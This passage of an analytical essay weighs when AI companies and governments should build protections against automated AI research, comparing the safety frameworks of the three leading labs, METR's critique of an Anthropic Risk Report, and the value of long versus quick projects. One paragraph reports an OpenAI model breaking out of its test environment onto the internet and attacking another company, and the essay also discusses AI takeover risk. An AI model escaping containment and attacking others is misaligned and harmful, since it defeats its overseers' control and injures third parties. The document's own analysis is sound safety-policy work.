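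Companies that wait until AI gets close may also have too little time left to prepare. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of the AC, so a company that waits for the AC before starting an 18-month project has at least a 30% chance of finishing after superintelligence arrives.

Some protections must work before anyone can test for the capability. A company has to secure its computers before it starts training a dangerous model, because a thief can take the model as soon as it exists. That deadline can fall months before the company can measure what the model can do. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company built an SAR soon, China could probably copy its training method and perhaps take the model itself.

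People could take even longer to agree that a system is AGI. A protection that takes effect only once the LEAP panel recognises AGI could come long after a company began using that system internally.

### Triggering protections by measured capability

A company can promise to have protections in place once its models reach a measured level of capability, rather than by a set date. The trigger then comes sooner if progress speeds up, without anyone revising a forecast, and the company avoids spending on defences it doesn't need if progress stalls. It also doesn't have to decide whether Kokotajlo or Lifland is right about when the AC will arrive.

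The trigger gives enough notice only if it lies far enough below the dangerous level. A model might reach the trigger just after a test, so the company may not notice until the next one, and it then needs the whole lead time to build the protection. For a measure that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon,

margin in doublings = (time between tests + lead time) ÷ doubling time

With tests every six months and an 18-month lead time, the company needs 24 months of warning. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would double 6.7 times in that period, growing about a hundredfold. If the danger began at a horizon of 2,000 hours (a working year), the trigger would have to be 20 hours. At the older doubling time of seven months, horizons would double only 3.4 times, so the trigger could be about 185 hours. The leading models had horizons of about 40 hours in November 2026,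 above the lower trigger but below the higher one.

Capability triggers therefore still depend on a forecast, though only of the growth rate over the next two years. The company can shrink the margin by finishing most of the work in advance. If the last step takes three months and tests come every three months, the company can set the trigger as high as 630 hours. This suggests using dates for projects that take years, and measured capability levels for steps that a company can take quickly, such as restricting who may use a model.

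Anthropic once had an explicit margin of this kind, called a "6x scaling buffer". If the six refers to effective compute, the buffer would last about eight months at Kwa's estimate of 13-fold growth a year, and only five months if AI doubled the pace of software progress. Anthropic said in October 2024, in its record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict such buffers with its techniques and relied on rough predictions instead. In the same revision, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Both changes were understandable, but together they left less margin for unexpectedly fast progress.

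### What the three leading companies measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written framework that includes a threshold for AI doing AI research. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The policy also commits the company to publishing Risk Reports, which it does every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

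OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The framework has two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model counts as High for self-improvement if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It counts as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

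Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, one level covered AI that had substantially sped up AI progress, and another covered AI able to do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it said it would run early-warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a level. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* adds that the company sets alert thresholds below the critical levels.

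| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | High: an engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace a research team |
| When the company checks | Every three to six months, with extra updates for individual models | Before major releases | At intervals short enough to give notice |
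| What must then be in place | A more comprehensive Risk Report | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Strong security, and an approved argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Margin | No fixed buffer | High comes before Critical | Alert thresholds below the critical levels |

A company whose AI had doubled the pace of progress would reach Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. The obligations also differ. Anthropic's February 2026 report says only that the company would have to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive if it lost confidence that its models were below the threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines which safeguards would be good enough.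 Without that definition, nobody can estimate how long the safeguards would take to prepare.

Protections tied to research thresholds have to cover use inside the company, because that is where AI does the research. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its review to large internal deployments for this reason. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to help it spot risks. In the part of the framework on AI research, the tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), while research ability still has only critical levels.

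Outsiders have little say in whether a model has crossed these lines. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's testing, named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not done so as of August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

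### The forecast inside Anthropic's Risk Report

A test shows what a model can do on the day it is tested, but the company keeps using and improving its models until the next test. Any claim that the risk is low until the next test includes a forecast that no model will cross the threshold before then.

Such forecasts are harder to defend when arrival may be close. Lifland and colleagues give an SAR more than a 50% chance of arriving during 2027. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, it is at least 25% in each six-month interval between tests. A company that accepted this forecast and wanted no more than a 5% chance of reaching an SAR between tests would have to test about every five weeks.

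Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on a forecast of this kind. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because the company's models had become too good for most of its autonomy tests. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

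METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous survey couldn't establish that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

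Five of the 16 employees initially chose an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of these conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-ups could only have moved the result toward lower risk. The wording also favored lower answers, because the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

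METR's other main objection was that the argument would not have ruled out a large acceleration with people still in charge, even if the survey had shown that full automation was very unlikely. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, because AI might conceivably automate dangerous work in biology or hacking first.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Public use is reasonable evidence about a model already on the market, but it would not help with a new model before its release or with one that a company used only internally. In those cases, the deadline has to come from a forecast.

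Anthropic had the power to veto publication of METR's review. The review was published without redactions, but METR wants to end such veto powers in future.

### How thresholds fail

A test stops helping once models pass all of it, because a perfect score can't show that a model is still below a threshold. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. The Next Web reports that by August, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements. Limited time also restricts how much outside checks can add. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It mainly used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran a few tests itself.

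A company can respond to an unclear result by assuming the worst, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. But OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before, and under its framework a Critical model needs safeguards during development. Any protection the company had not yet built was therefore already late.

Companies also change the thresholds. In March 2025 Anthropic had one threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for a dramatic acceleration of progress. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, described the threshold as AI doubling the rate of progress. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. That month, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, it judged that a roughly fourfold gain in productivity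 was well short of what would double progress. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold gain in research labour would be just enough to double it, so the judgment depended on how the company converted productivity gains into progress.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. A company can have good reasons for such a change, since early definitions were often vague and nobody could test for them. But when it changes a threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders can't tell whether the company found the danger was smaller than it had thought or became less willing to act.

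Even an unchanged threshold can be ambiguous. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that in July an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment onto the internet and attacked another company. Some experts thought this crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. Another thought the threshold might require a more severe attack, such as taking control of a computer's operating system.

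Anthropic's doubling threshold is numerical, but the measurements aren't precise enough to show whether the company has crossed it. SiliconANGLE reports that in August Anthropic judged it had not yet reached the threshold, but with less confidence than before. After METR published its assessment in November, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it, as quoted by Mowshowitz. METR's estimate was 2, with a range that went up to 3. If the true figure can be one and a half times the estimate, a company that wants its protections ready before progress doubles should act when its estimate reaches about 1.3.

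The measure is also slow, because a company can see that progress has sped up only after it has built several better models. METR's warning that Anthropic's models of 15 July might already be past the early-warning threshold came out only on 5 November. At the current rate, the time horizon would have doubled once in the 16 weeks between those dates.

Protections can fail to be ready even when the trigger works. Anthropic had filters against biological weapons, but according to a headline in The Next Web, it ran 133 million chats with contractors while the filters were switched off. A planner should therefore count a protection as ready when it covers every use of the model, which may be well after the team finishes building the protection.

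### Using delay to gain time

If a protection can't be ready in time, a company or government can try to delay the threshold. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capability improvements so that risk prevention has time to catch up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

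Amodei said that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. No incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use any better methods its researchers have found, so the later model should also be more capable.

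Which estimate applies depends on the threat. A team securing this particular model against theft must be ready by the day the model exists, so it gains the full six weeks. A government preparing for automated research anywhere in the industry gains two or three days, which makes almost no difference to an 18-month project. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could help more than the postponement, because it may shorten the lead time for protections as well as slow AI development.

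Waiting periods delay research more. Under this approach, a company finishes a model but may not use it to improve later models until a set time has passed. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's model gives these median delays, with wide ranges around them:

| Waiting period | Delay to an SAR | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
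|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months |

The second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Even then, a two-month delay isn't enough for a project that hasn't started. An 18-month project that starts in December 2026 will finish in June 2028, while the November forecasts have a median for an SAR no later than the end of 2027. The SAR would have to be delayed by at least five months for the project to have an even chance of finishing first.

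Amodei's proposals would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this, but he would prefer to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He expects disputes about individual models to be unavoidable because no one can assess the risks well today. A limit on computing power avoids some of these disputes because officials can enforce it without first deciding how dangerous a model is.

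Amodei and Lifland disagree most about the lead time. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and then a negotiated international slowdown. In July his colleagues proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies slow down alone, they can't delay longer than that without losing their lead, so they could cover only the last part of an 18-month project. If alignment takes many years, as Lifland expects, they would need China to slow down too.

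## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Funders, researchers and governments have to choose which projects to start. A probability distribution over arrival dates lets them compare work that helps next year with work that takes a decade.

### What a five-year project is worth

For each possible arrival date t, take its probability P(t) and multiply it by V(t), what the project achieves if AI arrives then. Adding up the results gives

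value of the project = Σ P(t) × V(t)

where "never" counts as one of the dates.

In his Forethought essay, Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an impact, including the time to find a publisher, write it and reach enough readers. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book has no effect when AI arrives first and its full effect otherwise, its expected value is about 80% of what he would have estimated without considering AI. Ord used to believe there wasn't time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

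Real projects rarely go from having no value to having their full value all at once. A book that comes out a month before AI arrives can't do much, and a new organisation does some good before it is fully grown. The formula allows for both cases because V(t) can rise gradually.

Whether a 20% loss matters depends on the alternative. Suppose one project is worth 1 and delivers its value immediately, while another is worth 2 but takes five years and achieves nothing if AI arrives sooner. If p is the chance of arrival within five years, the longer project's expected value is 2 × (1 − p), which is more than 1 only if p is below 50%. To match the quick project, the longer one has to be worth 1/(1 − p) times as much when completed. That is 1.25 times as much at Ord's 20%, 5 times at 80% and 10 times at 90%.

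The choice therefore depends on whose forecast one uses. The table includes Greenblatt's forecast, as Trevor Levin reports it on Multiplier, which gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031.

| Forecast | Event | Chance within about five years | Value of the longer project |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Below 20% | Above 1.6 |
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | 20% | 1.6 |
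| Greenblatt, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 50% | About 1 |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Slightly over 50% | Slightly under 1 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI, if nobody slows down | More than 35–65%, which is the chance before 2028 | Less than 0.7–1.3 |

A possible slowdown makes the longer project more attractive than it appears in the last row. Suppose the chance of arrival within five years is 80% without a slowdown, and the planner sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that lasts beyond those five years. The overall chance of arrival then falls to 56%, and the longer project's value rises from 0.4 to 0.88. The quick project is still the better choice, but a five-year project worth 2.5 would now be better than the quick one.

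### Weighting periods by what people can still change

People will make important decisions about AI both before and after any milestone, so work doesn't become useless on the day of arrival. Levin therefore asks when the most important decisions will come and how much one person's work could affect them in each period. In his example, a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 makes the student 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036.

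If AI arrives at the end of 2033 and only work before then counts, skipping the degree and taking it are equally good. Someone who skips it works for seven years, while someone who takes it works for five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years. Levin then replaces the single date with Greenblatt's rough estimate of how the important decisions are spread over time. He multiplies the early share by 3, because he thinks work counts for more if the crucial period comes soon, and divides the latest share by 3.

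| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

On the unweighted shares, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work at once, with 63 (1.4 × 45) against 60 (15 + 25 + 20). On the weighted shares, the degree scores only 70% as much as starting work.

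Levin adapted his multipliers from a 2024 internal survey that had asked a slightly different question, and he warns that they could be completely wrong. But starting work at once beats getting the degree if work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years, so the conclusion would hold with a factor much smaller than 3. The conclusion is more sensitive to how much the degree helps. With Levin's multipliers, a degree that doubled the student's effectiveness would be as good as starting work at once.

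### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

Levin's multipliers are estimates of leverage, or how much a given amount of work achieves if AI arrives at a particular time. He draws on Greenblatt for reasons to think leverage is higher if AI arrives soon. The world will have prepared less and few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them can make more difference. They can also aim their work better, since they probably know which companies will build the systems, what methods those companies will use and which political leaders will be in power.

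Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, similarly argued that people should favour risks that might come early, because extra work on a problem has diminishing returns and more people are likely to join later. Suppose 1,000 people will have worked on AI risk if AI arrives early and 10,000 if it arrives late, and each doubling of the workforce achieves the same amount. One more person then adds ten times as much in the early case, so a 10% chance of early arrival deserves slightly more of that person's attention than a 90% chance of late arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought early arrival relatively unlikely when he wrote. Anyone who accepts the November forecasts has a further reason to focus on early arrival, because those forecasts give it a high probability.

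Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, accepts that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous. But MacAskill and Taylor think people have overlooked that preventing a takeover by AI is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They compared full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they estimated the chance that civilisation would avoid other failures, such as a handful of people seizing control, a catastrophic war or pandemic, or a hasty commitment to bad values.

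Taylor estimates that preventing a takeover is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. Both put the value for 2045 well below the value for 2035. Early arrival makes power more likely to end up in very few hands, while late arrival makes authoritarian governments, especially China's, more likely to control more of the future. If arrival in 2027 and 2035 were equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover in the 2035 case by one percentage point would do better to focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's estimate, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

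MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that people who know the field well and can start immediately meet that condition. They are less convinced about funders, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until new organisations have had time to grow, and they recommend that funders aim closer to 2035. They tentatively suggest 2045 for people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, because that work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely if it has more time.

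The estimates are fragile. MacAskill's value for the 2027 case is about a fifth of Taylor's, and the two write that they could easily have ranked early arrival highest on another day. The difference between workers and funders is more robust because it depends mainly on how quickly each can use their resources. Their note also leaves out how likely each case is. A funder who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 would need more than a 54% advantage to keep aiming at 2035.

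### Why some long projects are still worth starting

Ord's examples of work that takes years include founding a research field, completing a doctorate, rising through a government department and training students. Such work is attractive mainly because its effects can grow. In 2009, he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that the organization has done thousands of times as much good as his own giving would have. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

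These are successes, and many organisations and fields founded in the same years presumably achieved little. Ord also couldn't have known when he began that AI wouldn't arrive first. A fairer guide to typical growth is MacAskill and Taylor's estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large after nine years, but at most 25% larger after one.

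Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for when AI might arrive. A person's best option is often several times better than the next one, which can make up for a large chance that its results come too late.

The best order for the work also depends on the arrival date. In an earlier paper, Ord argued that choosing a direction, improving one's own abilities and recruiting others are especially valuable early, while other kinds of labour are worth more later. A researcher who expects AI in 2027 should therefore be well past the recruiting stage, but one who shares Ord's median of 2038 has reason to keep improving their skills and recruiting for several more years.

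Late arrival would also mean a different world. If transformative AI comes in 2035, two more presidential terms will have passed in the United States, and other companies may lead the industry. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. By 2035 China will have had 13 years under American export controls to develop its own chip industry, and mass unemployment might have led voters to demand regulation that looks impossible now.

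He concludes from this that people should be more open to plans that couldn't work today, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments. They should also avoid statements that would discredit them if AI took longer than expected.

Greenblatt counts familiarity with today's companies and leaders as a reason to prepare for early arrival, whereas Ord warns against relying on that familiarity. Both can be right, because work tailored to them is most valuable if AGI arrives soon but goes out of date fastest if it doesn't.

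### Hedging against early arrival or betting on it

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge, which means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks they do far too little of this. He suspects that specialists in AI risk, by contrast, may be betting on early arrival and leaving too little effort for late arrival, though he concedes that nobody knows how all their effort is divided. One participant in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says that people working to reduce existential risk fairly strongly overemphasise plans that help if AGI comes within ten years. Levin isn't sure that the field's present division of effort differs much from his weighted shares.

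METR's November report on Anthropic led some people to call for a much larger shift of effort towards early arrival. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. He argues that in many cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He thinks most people in AI safety who don't do technical work are pursuing plans that won't produce results in that time. He says they should instead press the companies to slow down voluntarily, lobby California's government or, if a very serious incident occurs, lobby the federal government. He recommends that technical researchers outside the companies measure AI progress and gather evidence of risk to help justify a pause.

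Jurkovic's conclusion follows fairly directly from his forecast, but the forecast has changed a lot. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he planned around a median of 2027. On 12 February 2026 he added a note moving the median to the end of 2029, and on 17 November he returned it to around the end of 2027. Anyone who treated his median as a deadline would have accepted a three-year project in February and abandoned it in November. Someone who valued the same project using a full probability distribution over arrival dates would have lowered their estimate, perhaps from 60% of the project's full value to 35%, and might still have continued if the alternatives were poor.

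A campaign for a slowdown also affects the value of other projects. If it succeeds, projects that need five years get enough time, so the people running them have a reason to want some of their colleagues to join the campaign.

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 would allow, or if it counts on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. He adds that he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

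This test is hard for a single project to pass. A new research field can't help much within a year, and an emergency campaign may have nothing left to do after that. The test makes more sense for a whole community, whose members can specialise. Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and secondary-school students on later arrival, even if they all have the same forecast.

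A simple model shows why a community should rarely put all its effort into one case. Suppose each doubling of effort on either case adds the same benefit, multiplied by a weight for how likely that case is and how much is at stake. Effort should then be divided in proportion to the weights, so if early arrival has a weight of 70%, it should get 70% of the effort. If 95% of people worked on early arrival instead, one more person working on late arrival would achieve about eight times as much as one more on early arrival (30/5 compared with 70/95). Jurkovic could therefore be right that most people should switch, and Ord could also be right that some should not.

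Ord also warns against two mistakes he thinks are common in government. One is to hear that experts disagree and then plan for whichever date in their range is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't erupt, because experts consider that credible too. The mayor should prepare for an eruption even though it probably won't happen.

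The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty resolves. Ord expects that to happen only when the events are already under way, leaving time for only the crudest responses. METR's report moved many forecasts, but forecasters still disagreed about 2027, and an organisation that had waited for the report before hiring its first staff would have lost most of 2026. Waiting is reasonable for choices that people can make quickly later, such as which bill to support, but a minister who wants a team of experienced inspectors by 2030 has to start recruiting while people still disagree about the arrival date.
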